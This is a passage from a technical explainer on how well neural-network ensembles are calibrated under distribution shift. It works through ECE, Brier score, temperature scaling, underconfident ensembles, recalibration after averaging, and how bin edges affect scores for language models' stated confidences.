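0.60 |        .           o
0.55 |    x       o
0.50 |.   o
     +-----------------------------------------
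     0.5     0.6     0.7     0.8     0.9     1.0   confidence
single    50      50     100     200     600
ensemble 100     100     150     200     450
```

The crosses lie on or very near the diagonal, while the circles are well below it. ECE is 0.105 for the single network and 0.0185 for the ensemble. The ensemble also has 150 fewer predictions in the top bin than the single network.

The overall signed gap falls by 0.0905. If the single network is typical of the ensemble's members, lower confidence accounts for 0.0525 of this and higher accuracy for 0.038. A lower ECE alone therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from lower confidence.

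With only 1,000 images, the ensemble's ECE of 0.0185 is consistent with perfect calibration, because a calibrated model with the same confidences would score about 0.019 on average from noise alone. The ensemble's signed gap is only 1.3 standard errors from zero, whereas the single network's is more than 11.

### The founding experiments

The usual reference for ensembles of neural networks is *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation Using Deep Ensembles* by Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2017). *Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Residual Neural Networks* by Wandzik, Vicente Garcia and Krüger (2020) reports that Lakshminarayanan and his colleagues gave each network equal weight and used adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to mislead a network) in training. They also tested the ensembles on inputs unlike the training data, but nobody had yet systematically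 compared many methods under increasing shift.

Ovadia and colleagues made that comparison in 2019, using the corrupted images described earlier and ensembles of ten ordinary networks. They used 20-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and 50-layer networks on ImageNet. The 16 corruptions at five intensities gave 80 shifted versions of each test set.

Besides single networks, temperature scaling and ensembles, they tested two other ways of averaging predictions. Monte Carlo dropout repeats a prediction with different random parts of one network switched off each time and averages the results, here over 128 repeats. Stochastic variational inference (SVI) learns a range of plausible values for each weight and averages predictions over weights drawn from those ranges. They also tested a version of each method that needed less computation because it randomised only the last layer.

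For each method, they report the quartiles of ECE over the corrupted test sets:

| Method | CIFAR-10: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | ImageNet: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
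| Dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.069 | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.034 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| SVI | 0.029 | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – | – |
| Last-layer SVI | 0.058 | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.065 | 0.106 | 0.148 |

The ensemble's median ECE was less than a third of the single network's on both data sets. Its advantage was clearest at the upper quartile, where it had the lowest ECE of any method by a wide margin. The quartiles are calculated separately for each method, so two methods' medians may come from different corruptions.

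The results for temperature scaling make it very likely that the single network was overconfident. The table alone doesn't show this, because ECE measures the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy but not its direction. On photographs of house numbers, which the CIFAR-10 networks had never seen, temperature scaling gave the most spread-out probabilities of all the methods, so the fitted T must have lowered confidence. Temperature scaling also reduced ECE at every quartile without changing accuracy. If the single network had been mostly underconfident, lowering its confidence would have raised its ECE.

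The dropout results support the idea that averaging helps when the averaged networks can differ. Ordinary dropout, which changes the network at many layers, came close to the ensemble except under strong shift. Last-layer dropout, which leaves most of the network unchanged, was slightly worse than the single network on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, however, it did about as well as temperature scaling, so differences between the averaged networks can't be the whole explanation. Wandzik and colleagues obtain a similar average by skipping random blocks of layers in one network, and report better calibration than with the same network without skipping.

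An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many weights as one network, and this size difference alone might have explained the result. To check, Ovadia and colleagues trained networks with twice as many filters (the pattern detectors in each layer). These were neither more accurate nor better calibrated than the originals under medium and strong shift. Doubling the filters multiplies the number of weights by only about four, so the larger networks were still smaller than the ensemble. But if size were the main cause, one would expect a fourfold increase to help at least a little.

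The main drawback of ensembles is that ten networks take ten times the computation and storage of one. Fewer may be enough, since most of the improvement in Brier score on blurred images came from the first five networks, although the score kept improving up to 50. Ovadia and colleagues recommend using about five. Dropout stores only one network, but running it 128 times for each image takes more computation than running ten networks once.

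Plain averaging may not be the best way to combine an ensemble's members. *Improving Deep Ensembles by Estimating Confusion Matrices* (2025) describes averaging as strong on both accuracy and calibration, but criticises it for weighting all members equally even when one is better at recognising animals and another at vehicles. *Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation in Classification* (2024) starts from the range of probabilities that the members give to each class. With two classes, its method is equivalent to taking the middle of the range. If three networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.35, the average is 0.75 and the middle of the range is 0.65, so a single outlying network has more influence. In tests with five-member ensembles, the method had a lower ECE than averaging on corrupted CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images.

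### Why temperature scaling fails under shift

Temperature scaling worked well on CIFAR-10 under mild shift but lost much of its effect as the corruption grew. It reduced ECE by 61% relative to a single network at the lower quartile and the median, but by only 38% at the upper quartile. On ImageNet, its reductions at the same three points were 46%, 29% and 21%. The ensemble's were 61%, 69% and 68%, so its relative advantage over a single network did not shrink.

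A temperature T fitted on unshifted images stays fixed under shift, so it can leave a network overconfident. Suppose a two-class network has a confidence of 0.95 on every unshifted image and is right 92% of the time. A T of about 1.2 lowers its confidence to 0.92. On blurred images, its accuracy falls to 60%, but its raw confidence falls only to 0.85. The same T then gives a confidence of 0.81, which is still 0.21 too high. Removing the gap would take a T of about 4.3, and finding that value requires labelled blurred images.

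An ensemble's confidence depends on how much its members disagree about each image, so it can change in response to a corruption that nobody anticipated, without anyone refitting a setting.

Calibration on unshifted data was also a poor guide to calibration under shift. Ovadia and colleagues rotated MNIST digits or moved them sideways. Temperature scaling calibrated the network well on the original test set, but on the shifted digits nearly every other method except the plain single network had a better Brier score.

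### Where ensembles did not win

At the lower quartile on CIFAR-10, temperature scaling had a lower ECE than the ensemble (0.022 against 0.031). The lower quartile probably reflects mild corruptions, under which the single network is only slightly overconfident. Averaging may overcorrect there, so some of the ensemble's ECE could come from underconfidence, which later evaluations found in some ensembles. A change from underconfidence to overconfidence would also help explain why the ensemble's ECE barely rose between the lower quartile and the median, while the single network's more than doubled. This is a guess, because the published quartiles don't include signed gaps between confidence and accuracy.

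Dropout also beat the ensemble at the lower quartile on both data sets and, narrowly, at the median on CIFAR-10 (0.034 against 0.037). On MNIST, SVI was the most robust method under strong shift, despite having the lowest accuracy on the original test digits. Ovadia and colleagues found SVI hard to train on larger problems, and they warn that the order of the methods on MNIST doesn't carry over to other data sets.

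The clearest exception came from advertising data. The company Criteo published 37 million examples, and the task is to predict whether somebody will click on an advertisement, which happens about a quarter of the time. To create a shift, Ovadia and colleagues replaced values of the categorical features with random ones, at rates that set the intensity. The quartiles for four of the methods were:

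| Method | ECE: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Brier score: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.041 | 0.097 | 0.135 | 0.353 | 0.385 | 0.409 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.055 | 0.113 | 0.149 | 0.355 | 0.391 | 0.416 |
| Ensemble | 0.044 | 0.100 | 0.141 | 0.336 | 0.366 | 0.395 |
| Dropout | 0.043 | 0.085 | 0.116 | 0.350 | 0.373 | 0.393 |

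The ensemble's ECE was slightly worse than the single network's at every quartile. But the ensemble had the best Brier score at the lower quartile and the median, and only dropout beat it at the upper quartile. ECE alone therefore does not show the improvement from adding nine networks.

Ovadia and colleagues report that the ensemble's separation of clicks from non-clicks degraded fastest of all as the shift increased, and that the ensemble did better on the calibration part of the Brier score for most of the range. The two measures of calibration therefore disagree, and the difference doesn't seem to come from better separation, which the Brier score rewards but ECE doesn't.

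One possible reason is that the Brier score squares the gaps. Suppose one model has a gap of 0.10 on every prediction, and another has a gap of 0.18 on half its predictions and none on the rest. The second has the lower ECE (0.09 against 0.10) but the larger average squared gap (0.016 against 0.010). The single network may have resembled the second model, with some very large errors. Its median log loss of 0.788, against 0.552 for the ensemble, supports this. Giving every advertisement a 25% chance of a click would give a log loss of only 0.562, so the single network must have made some very confident mistakes.

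Averaging may also explain why the ensemble's ECE was no better here. Most advertisements get no click, so the members probably agree on "no click" most of the time, and when they agree, the ensemble's confidence is the average of theirs.

Temperature scaling raised ECE at all three quartiles. This could happen if the network was slightly underconfident on the unshifted data. The fitted T would then be below 1, which would raise the network's confidence and add to the overconfidence caused by the shift.

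### Accuracy above a threshold

Ovadia and colleagues also plot accuracy against confidence in a way that is easy to mistake for a reliability diagram. Their curves, which follow the 2017 paper by Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, show the accuracy of all predictions whose confidence is above a threshold, not just of those in one bin. For the two invented models, the curves have these values:

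| Threshold | Single: predictions kept | Accuracy | Ensemble: predictions kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.784 | 1,000 | 0.822 |
| 0.6 | 950 | 0.799 | 900 | 0.851 |
| 0.7 | 900 | 0.813 | 800 | 0.875 |
| 0.8 | 800 | 0.838 | 650 | 0.906 |
| 0.9 | 600 | 0.880 | 450 | 0.940 |

The single network is overconfident in every bin, and its accuracy on predictions with confidence between 0.7 and 0.8 is only 0.62. At a threshold of 0.7, its accuracy is 0.813, because the curve also counts more confident predictions, which are right more often. Someone who reads the plot as a reliability diagram would mistake this for underconfidence. A curve below the diagonal does prove overconfidence, because every prediction it counts has a confidence above the threshold. The single network's curve is below the diagonal at 0.9.

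The number of predictions kept also matters. At a confidence threshold of 0.9, the ensemble is right on 94% of the 450 predictions it keeps, and the single network is right on 88% of its 600. A model could raise this accuracy just by being confident less often, so it is fairer to compare similar numbers of predictions. The ensemble still does better that way, with 90.6% accuracy on its 650 most confident predictions.

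These curves are useful for inputs that belong to none of the classes a network knows, because every prediction on such an input is wrong. In one test, Ovadia and colleagues trained a text classifier on posts from ten internet discussion groups, then tested it on a mix of posts from those groups and ten others. In another, they trained a classifier to recognise ten classes of bacteria from their DNA, then tested it on a mix that included sequences from 60 unfamiliar classes. Ensembles did best in both tests. But in the DNA test, even the ensemble was right less than 65% of the time when its confidence was at least 0.9, so it was overconfident by more than 0.25 on those predictions.

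### Whether other bins could change the result

Ovadia and colleagues write the formula for ECE with S bins but don't give a value for S. They explain the advantage of equal-mass bins but don't say whether they used them, so readers can't assume that the scores come from ten equal-width bins. The documentation for their released code and data, *uq benchmark 2019*, doesn't give the number of bins either.

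The choice of bins hardly matters for the main result, because it has little effect on the score of a network that is overconfident throughout. In the invented example, the single network scores 0.105 with either one bin or ten, while the ensemble scores 0.0145 with one bin and 0.0185 with ten. Finer bins would raise the ensemble's score by adding noise, but a calibrated model would need roughly 150 filled bins to score 0.105 on 1,000 images, and with that many bins the single network's score would have risen too.

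On CIFAR-10, the single network and the ensemble differ even more, by 0.090 at the median and 0.178 at the upper quartile. With ten to twenty bins and the 10,000 test images, a calibrated model with confidences near 0.8 would have an expected calibration error of only 0.010 to 0.014 from noise alone.

Cancellation within bins seems very unlikely to have reversed the ranking of the ensemble and the single network at the median. It would have to lower the ensemble's measured error by at least 0.090 while barely lowering the single network's. The Brier score and log loss, which do not use bins, also favour the ensemble on CIFAR-10, with median values of 0.299 and 0.653, compared with 0.425 and 1.120 for the single network. However, both scores also reward the ensemble's higher accuracy.

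The smaller differences are less reliable. Different bins could easily reverse the order of dropout and the ensemble at the CIFAR-10 median, where their errors differ by only 0.003. They might also reverse the lower-quartile result, where temperature scaling beat the ensemble by 0.009. The 80 test sets don't remove this uncertainty, because they all contain the same 10,000 images with different corruptions.

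Tests on unshifted images also show that the number of bins affects small calibration errors more than large ones. *How Flawed Is ECE?* reports that the ECE of three published network designs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 stayed nearly the same as the number of bins changed. In *Confidence Calibration with Bounded Error Using Transformations* (2021), a wide network on CIFAR-10 scored between 0.0255 and 0.0261 with three different bin counts, including 50 and 100, a variation of about 2%. After one form of recalibration, its score ranged from 0.0100 to 0.0148, a variation of nearly 50%.

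Comparing scores between papers is harder because the bins and the images can both differ, even when the papers all report results on "corrupted ImageNet". *Training on Test Data with Bayesian Adaptation for Covariate Shift* (2021) uses 20 equal-mass bins and averages over 15 corruptions instead of 16. Its first ImageNet experiments used a software package that generated the corrupted images again, and its images differed slightly from those the benchmark's creators had released.

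Anyone can check the bins in the 2019 comparison, because *uq benchmark 2019* includes the predictions as well as the code. The CIFAR-10 file has probabilities and correct labels for five independently trained copies of each method. Google's *uncertainty metrics* library takes such probabilities and labels, lets the user set the number of bins, and draws reliability diagrams. A reader could use both to replace the invented diagram above with a real one for any of the corruptions. The ImageNet file contains only the ensemble's averaged probabilities, so a reader can rescore the ensemble in the same way but can't see how much its ten networks disagreed.

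## Wider evaluations and underconfident ensembles

The 2019 comparison used mostly artificial shifts and trained its networks from random initial weights. Later researchers tested ensembles on shifts that occur in practice, on networks pretrained on other data, and with newer training recipes. Ensembles still reduced overconfidence on images, often by a lot, but did little to reduce it in two fine-tuned text models. An ensemble of calibrated members tends to be underconfident, which ECE alone doesn't show.

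### Realistic shifts and a signed score

In *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) used six data sets from WILDS, a collection in which the shift between training and test data comes from the application itself. In iWildCam, for example, a network identifies animals in camera-trap photographs, and the test photographs come from cameras in new places. For the five classification tasks, they fine-tuned pretrained networks, which means they continued training them on the new task.

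They computed ECE with ten equal-width bins and also reported a signed version, which leaves out the absolute value. Without it, the bins drop out of the sum, so the signed version is the overall signed gap with its sign reversed. The figures below have the sign turned round, so a positive gap still means overconfidence:

| Test data | Single network: accuracy | Signed gap | Ensemble: accuracy | Signed gap | Fall in mean confidence |
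|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (animals, new cameras) | 0.708 | +0.140 | 0.752 | +0.015 | 0.081 |
| FMoW (satellite images, other years) | 0.518 | +0.353 | 0.569 | +0.128 | 0.174 |
| RxRx1 (cells, new laboratory batches) | 0.083 | +0.262 | 0.122 | +0.061 | 0.162 |
| CIFAR-10, strongest corruption | 0.689 | +0.217 | 0.733 | +0.075 | 0.098 |
| Amazon reviews, new reviewers | 0.655 | +0.067 | 0.659 | +0.058 | 0.005 |
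| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 0.916 | +0.012 | 0.916 | +0.010 | 0.002 |

The last column can be calculated from the others, since mean confidence is accuracy plus the signed gap. The ensembles on the WILDS tasks had four or five members.

Ten-bin ECE equals the size of the signed gap to three decimal places everywhere in this table except the ensembles on iWildCam (0.019) and RxRx1 (0.071). Most of these models therefore erred in the same direction at nearly every level of confidence, so the choice of bins hardly matters here.

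The 2019 result holds on the image tasks. The ensembles were more accurate and much less overconfident, and most of the drop in overconfidence came from lower confidence. They were still far from calibrated on the harder tasks. In the FMoW region with the lowest accuracy, the single network was overconfident by 0.526 and the ensemble by 0.271.

Substitutes that need less computation were less reliable. The Laplace approximation takes one trained network, estimates how far the weights of its last layer could plausibly vary, and averages predictions over that range. It added no noticeable training time and reduced ECE on iWildCam from 0.140 to 0.053, but on FMoW it raised ECE from 0.353 to 0.449 and lowered accuracy from 0.518 to 0.371. Dropout hardly changed ECE on either data set.

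Seligmann and colleagues also tested a 20-layer network on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. These are the signed gaps at four intensities:

| Method | Clean images | Intensity 1 | Intensity 3 | Intensity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | +0.045 | +0.080 | +0.128 | +0.217 |
| Ensemble | −0.003 | +0.003 | +0.027 | +0.075 |
| Dropout | −0.007 | +0.004 | +0.047 | +0.141 |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | −0.031 | −0.026 | 0.000 | +0.069 |
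| SWAG | −0.042 | −0.047 | −0.031 | +0.012 |
| Ensemble of SWAG networks | −0.099 | −0.117 | −0.117 | −0.082 |

SWAG saves a network's weights at intervals late in training, fits a Gaussian distribution to them, and averages predictions over weights drawn from it. An ensemble of SWAG or dropout networks therefore averages predictions within each network and then across networks.

The ensemble of dropout networks goes from underconfidence to overconfidence as the images become more corrupted. Its ECE first falls from 0.031 to 0.011 and then rises to 0.069, so someone who saw only ECE might think that moderate corruption improves the method. The ordinary ensemble's gap between confidence and accuracy also changes sign. A similar change could explain why the 2019 ensemble's ECE barely rose at first, but the gap here is only 0.003 on either side of zero, so it is weak evidence for that explanation.

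Seligmann and colleagues conclude that an ensemble is typically less confident than its members but not automatically better calibrated. For example, a single SWAG network was already underconfident by 0.042 on clean images, and ensembling more than doubled that underconfidence.

### Why text ensembles made so little difference

Both text tasks used DistilBERT, a pretrained transformer. In the group of comments with the lowest accuracy, where reducing overconfidence was most needed, the ensemble was overconfident by 0.349, barely less than a single network's 0.353.

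Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the ensemble members start from the same pretrained weights and end up at nearly the same solution. The small fall in confidence supports this, because averaging lowers confidence only when members disagree about the top class. Confidence fell by 0.005 or less on both text tasks, compared with 0.081 to 0.174 on the WILDS image tasks.

A shared starting point can't be the whole explanation, because the members of each image ensemble also shared pretrained weights and differed at the start only in their last layer. The amount of training doesn't explain it either, since the iWildCam (image) networks went through 97,000 updates and the CivilComments (text) networks through 84,000. But the learning rate was lower for text (0.00001, against 0.00003 to 0.0001 for images), so the text networks may have moved less from their common start.

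Ensembling did reduce overconfidence in text models that used last-layer variational inference, which the 2019 comparison also tested. On Amazon reviews, variational inference alone raised accuracy from 0.655 to 0.695 but also raised overconfidence from 0.067 to 0.154. Averaging five such networks lowered overconfidence to 0.105. Seligmann and colleagues say the failure of ordinary ensembles may be specific to DistilBERT. The result is also weak evidence about today's far larger language models.

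### Calibrated members, underconfident ensemble

Around 2020, published results seemed to conflict on whether the members of an ensemble should be calibrated. Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, gave a short proof that settles part of the question. Suppose each member's mean confidence equals its accuracy. An ensemble's mean confidence is never higher than the average of its members', so in the notation of the previous section

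$$g_{\text{ens}}=c_{\text{ens}}-a_{\text{ens}}\;\le\;\bar c-a_{\text{ens}}=-(a_{\text{ens}}-\bar a)$$

The ensemble is underconfident by at least as much as it improves on its members' average accuracy. Wu and Gales state the result the other way round: if the members and the ensemble are all calibrated in this overall sense, the ensemble can't be more accurate than its members are on average. People build ensembles largely to gain accuracy, so calibrating the members is usually the wrong goal. The proof also covers ensembles with unequal weights.

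Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, measured how large the effect can be. They trained networks on the full CIFAR-100 training set and compared five ways of using them:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 0.708 | 0.098 | 1.17 | 0.411 |
| Ensemble of these networks | 0.784 | 0.059 | 0.782 | 0.308 |
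| Single networks, each temperature-scaled | 0.708 | 0.021 | 1.07 | 0.396 |
| Ensemble of the scaled networks | 0.784 | 0.132 | 0.859 | 0.331 |
| Ensemble, temperature-scaled after averaging | 0.784 | 0.034 | 0.770 | 0.303 |

Calibrating the members before combining them raised the ensemble's ECE from 0.059 to 0.132. This ensemble's ECE would be at least 0.055 with any choice of bins. The calibrated members had an ECE of 0.021, so their mean confidence was at most 0.729. The ensemble's mean confidence was no higher, but its accuracy was 0.784, so it was underconfident by at least 0.055.

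In the second row, the fall in ECE from 0.098 to 0.059 was most likely a switch from overconfidence to milder underconfidence, although it looks like a partial correction. The single networks were overconfident, with a mean confidence of at most 0.806, so the ensemble's overall signed gap was at most +0.022, which is well below its ECE of 0.059. Rahaman and Thiery also report that the best temperature for an ensemble was below 1 in all their experiments, which means that the ensembles' confidence had to be raised.

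Averaging can also spoil calibration when the members always agree about the top class. Suppose two networks each output a confidence of 0.9 or 0.7 with equal probability, independently of each other. When both output 0.9 they are always right, when both output 0.7 they are right 60% of the time, and when they differ they are right 80% of the time. Each network is calibrated, since (1.0 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9 and (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7. But the average confidence is 0.9 where accuracy is 1.0, and 0.7 where accuracy is 0.6.

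The ensemble's confidences are too close together, and its true calibration error is 0.05 even though its signed gap is 0. This happens because two networks that agree with high confidence provide more evidence than either one alone, and averaging ignores this. Rahaman and Thiery prove that, in two-class problems, averaging calibrated members gives a calibrated ensemble only if the members are identical. On the measure they use, the ensemble's miscalibration grows with the average squared difference between the members' probabilities.

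### Equal scores for opposite errors

Suppose two models are right 80% of the time, one with a confidence of 0.85 on every prediction and the other with 0.75. Both have an ECE of 0.05, but temperature scaling needs a T above 1 to correct the first and below 1 to correct the second. If a clinic sends every doubtful case to a specialist, an overconfident model lets too many errors through, while an underconfident one refers too many cases. Seligmann and colleagues argue that overconfidence is worse when people use confidence to decide whether to trust a prediction.

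Their results include several real cases of this. At the strongest corruption of CIFAR-10, the ordinary ensemble was overconfident, with an ECE of 0.075, and the ensemble of SWAG networks was underconfident, with an ECE of 0.082. Their accuracies were almost equal (0.733 and 0.728), but the SWAG ensemble had the lower log loss (0.841 against 0.937), presumably because log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily.

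On iWildCam, ensembling the Laplace networks lowered confidence by about 0.05 and raised accuracy by about 0.045, which moved the signed gap from +0.052 to −0.046. ECE changed only from 0.053 to 0.046, so anyone who judged by ECE alone would conclude that ensembling had done very little.

The SWAG ensemble on CivilComments is the most awkward case. It was underconfident by 0.184 over all comments and overconfident by 0.183 on the group with the lowest accuracy. ECE was almost the same for both, but no single temperature could correct both, because any change that helped one would make the other worse.

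The signed gap can also hide miscalibration, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. On clean CIFAR-10 images, for instance, the ordinary ensemble's gap was 0.003 in absolute value, while its ECE was 0.010. Seligmann and colleagues therefore always report both numbers, which seems a sensible minimum.

### When training already lowers confidence

Mixup is a form of data augmentation that trains a network on blends of two examples. If an image is 70% cat and 30% dog, the network learns to give "cat" 0.7 and "dog" 0.3. Mixup often improves accuracy and also makes networks less confident on ordinary images. Ensembling these networks lowers confidence further.

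Rahaman and Thiery tested the combination on CIFAR-10 with only 1,000 training images:

| Training and combination | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Single network, standard augmentation | 0.637 | 0.207 |
| Single network, with mixup | 0.665 | 0.070 |
| Ensemble of 30 networks, with mixup | 0.707 | 0.139 |
| Same, temperature-scaled after averaging | 0.699 | 0.033 |

Mixup and ensembling each reduce overconfidence, but together they overshoot. A larger ensemble made it worse. In a related test, ECE rose from 0.073 for one network to 0.124 for four and 0.139 for fifteen, while the Brier score improved steadily from 0.464 to 0.432. The extra networks were making the predictions better overall and the confidence less accurate. (The recalibrated ensemble's slightly lower accuracy in the table has a simple cause: it gave up 50 of its 1,000 images to fit the temperature.)

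The problem also occurs with larger data sets and other kinds of ensembles. Rahaman and Thiery trained dropout networks with mixup on the full CIFAR-100 training set and found an average ECE of 0.049 for single networks and 0.091 for an ensemble of twenty.

Under shift, the same recipe can reverse the 2019 ranking. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, single networks trained with mixup on 1,000 images had an ECE of 0.066, and their ensemble had one of 0.151. The noise lowered a single network's accuracy only to about 59%, which was apparently not enough to cancel the ensemble's underconfidence. Whether an ensemble improves ECE under shift therefore depends on how confident its members were to begin with and how severe the shift is. Rahaman and Thiery mention a later method, CAMixup, as a promising way to adapt the augmentation.

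### Recalibrating after averaging

As a remedy, both papers recommend averaging first and then recalibrating the result. An average of probabilities has no raw scores to divide by T, so one divides the logarithm of each averaged probability by T and applies softmax. With a T of 0.8, ensemble probabilities of 0.60, 0.34 and 0.06 for three classes become about 0.65, 0.32 and 0.04.

Another option is to give every member the same temperature and choose the value that calibrates their average. Rahaman and Thiery found that this worked about as well. The members were then slightly overconfident, as expected, because averaging lowers confidence and raises accuracy, and the members' overconfidence has to offset both effects.

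In Wu and Gales's experiments on CIFAR-100, recalibrating after averaging helped more when the ensemble was badly calibrated. It reduced ECE from 0.116 to 0.022 for LeNet, an early image network, but only from 0.0158 to 0.0156 for a modern 121-layer network. They also combined recalibrated ensembles of four architectures, which had ECEs of 0.016 to 0.022 on their own. The combination was again slightly underconfident, with an ECE of 0.022, and recalibrating it reduced this to 0.012.

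Wu and Gales also tried a separate temperature for each of six ranges of confidence, which can raise some confidences and lower others. ECE fell from 0.018 to 0.012 for a wide network and rose slightly, from 0.016 to 0.017, for the 121-layer one. They chose the temperatures by minimising ECE, so these results may make the method look better than it is.

A fair comparison should apply temperature scaling to both ensembles and single networks, although many papers, including the 2019 comparison, treat it as an alternative to ensembles. In the CIFAR-100 results above, the ensemble's ECE is 0.059 to 0.098 lower than the single networks' before scaling. After each model is scaled with its own temperature, the single networks' ECE is lower by 0.021 to 0.034. The ensemble is still clearly the better model, with a log loss of 0.770 against 1.07 and an accuracy 7.6 percentage points higher. Much of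 the improvement in ECE from ensembles on unshifted data comes from a change in overall confidence that fitting a single temperature can also provide.

The fitted temperature can be wrong under distribution shift. In *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift*, Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023) attribute this to a difference in the network's error rate between the fitting data and the test data. Their 152-layer ImageNet network made about 27 errors for every 100 correct predictions on ordinary held-out images. When they fitted the temperature on easier or harder selections of those images, calibration on ordinary test images got worse. Shifted data create the same mismatch because they are harder.

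Zou and colleagues therefore fit two corrections, one on the ordinary held-out images and one on a selection with ten errors for every correct prediction. They blend the two according to how far the network's average confidence falls on the new images, so they need no labels for those images. They report that this generally improved calibration on shifted data without harming it on unshifted data.

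Recalibrating an underconfident ensemble on clean data can make it more overconfident under shift. The ensemble of dropout networks in the CIFAR-10 table was underconfident by 0.031 on clean images and overconfident by 0.069 at the strongest corruption. A temperature fitted on clean images would raise its confidence and so add to that 0.069. In Rahaman and Thiery's test with noisy images, recalibration reduced the ensemble's ECE from 0.151 to 0.017, but that ensemble started out far more underconfident and the shift was milder. A user who expects severe shift may reasonably leave some underconfidence in place.

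One good reason to calibrate members before averaging is that if one of two unlike networks is much more confident than the other, it dominates the average even when it is wrong. Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, paired a standard network with one trained to be robust to shift. Before averaging, they set each network's temperature so that its mean confidence matched its accuracy on unshifted data. The pair's accuracy averaged 74.5% over 11 natural shifts, compared with 65.2% for the standard network and 72.3% for the robust one.

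Their goal was accuracy, but the proof by Wu and Gales implies that averaging the two networks made calibration worse. On unshifted data the networks had a mean accuracy of 87.75% and the pair reached 90.3%, so the pair must have been underconfident by roughly 2.5 percentage points or more. Applying a second temperature after averaging would correct this without changing any predicted class.

### What varies together

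Comparisons between published models can show which ones are well calibrated but rarely why. The image and text tasks in WILDS differ in architecture, pretraining data, learning rate and number of classes, so the failure of the text ensembles could come from any of these. Accuracy also complicates the comparison, because a more accurate network is less overconfident at the same level of confidence. Temperature-scaling every model first removes only differences in overall confidence, so it doesn't solve this problem.

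Seligmann and colleagues first found that networks lost much of their accuracy on shifted images in Camelyon17, another WILDS data set. One type of layer in these networks rescaled internal signals using averages stored during training. When the researchers used the averages of each test batch instead, the difference in accuracy between shifted and unshifted images disappeared. They left the data set out of their main comparison because the loss was mostly due to this layer type.

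The training algorithm also affects calibration. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 with different optimizers, the procedures that update the weights. Muon, an optimizer that evens out the size of the updates in different directions, brought ECE close to zero on the training images but left the network severely overconfident on test images.

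Morosini and colleagues also tracked sharpness, which measures how steeply the training loss curves around the current weights. With ordinary stochastic gradient descent, test ECE rose and fell with sharpness during training (correlation 0.97). The correlation was 0.15 with the AdamW optimizer and −0.10 with Muon. An explanation of calibration that holds for one training method may therefore fail for another, even on the same network and data. The experiments used single networks with two hidden layers, so it remains unclear how these differences carry over to ensembles.

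A more informative test of the text result would compare an ensemble whose members are fine-tuned from several independently pretrained checkpoints with one whose members share a checkpoint. If only the first ensemble lowered confidence, the shared checkpoint would be the likely cause of the text result. If neither did, the cause might be the architecture or the task.

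## Language models that state their confidence

The DistilBERT networks in the text experiments assigned a probability to each of a few fixed classes. A large language model such as GPT-5.2 instead writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so researchers have to decide what counts as its confidence. They can then compute ECE from just the confidence in each answer and whether that answer was right.

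### Where the confidence comes from

Token probabilities are the closest equivalent of softmax confidence. At each step the model computes a probability for every token it could write next. On a multiple-choice question, one can use the probability of the letter it chooses as its confidence. A longer answer has several tokens, so its confidence depends on how one combines their probabilities. If the three tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95, their product is 0.68 but their average is 0.88.

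Companies often don't reveal these probabilities for the models they sell access to. Users can still ask the same question several times and measure the share of answers that agree, as with an ensemble, but each repeat costs as much as the first answer. It is cheaper to ask the model to state a number, usually from 0 to 100, along with its answer. For this reason, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) relied on stated confidence in *ConfidenceBench* to compare 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They caution that the number may partly reflect the wording of the prompt instead of the model's uncertainty.

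### When a stated value is also a bin edge

Stated confidences often equal a bin edge, which a softmax confidence such as 0.8137 almost never does. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. It states 90% confidence on 400 of them and gets 70% of those right, and it states 95% confidence on the other 600 and gets 99% of those right. The residuals sum to 280 − 360 = −80 for the first group and 594 − 570 = 24 for the second.

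With ten equal-width bins, ECE for the same answers depends on which bin includes 0.90. If the top bin includes it, the two sums partly cancel and ECE is 56/1,000 = 0.056. If the bin below includes it, nothing cancels and ECE is 104/1,000 = 0.104. With fifteen bins, an edge at 0.933 separates the two confidence values, and with twenty bins they are always in different bins, so in both cases ECE is 0.104 under either convention.

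*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) and *Beyond Confidence* (2023) include the upper edge in each bin, as Guo and colleagues do, which puts 0.90 in the lower bin. The formula in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) also includes the upper edge, but the text describes ten intervals covering [0, 1) and an eleventh bin for exactly 1. That description suggests intervals that include their lower edges, which would put 0.90 in the higher bin.

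Whatever the printed formula says, the code may put boundary values in either the upper or the lower bin. Scoring the 1,000 invented answers with ten bins shows which bin it uses for 0.90, because the result is 0.056 if that value goes in the upper bin and 0.104 if it goes in the lower one. This tests only one edge, and rounding can override the intended rule at others. In standard floating-point arithmetic, 3 × 0.1 is slightly more than 0.3, so code that computes its edges this way can put a stated 0.30 in the lower bin even when boundary values should go in the upper one.

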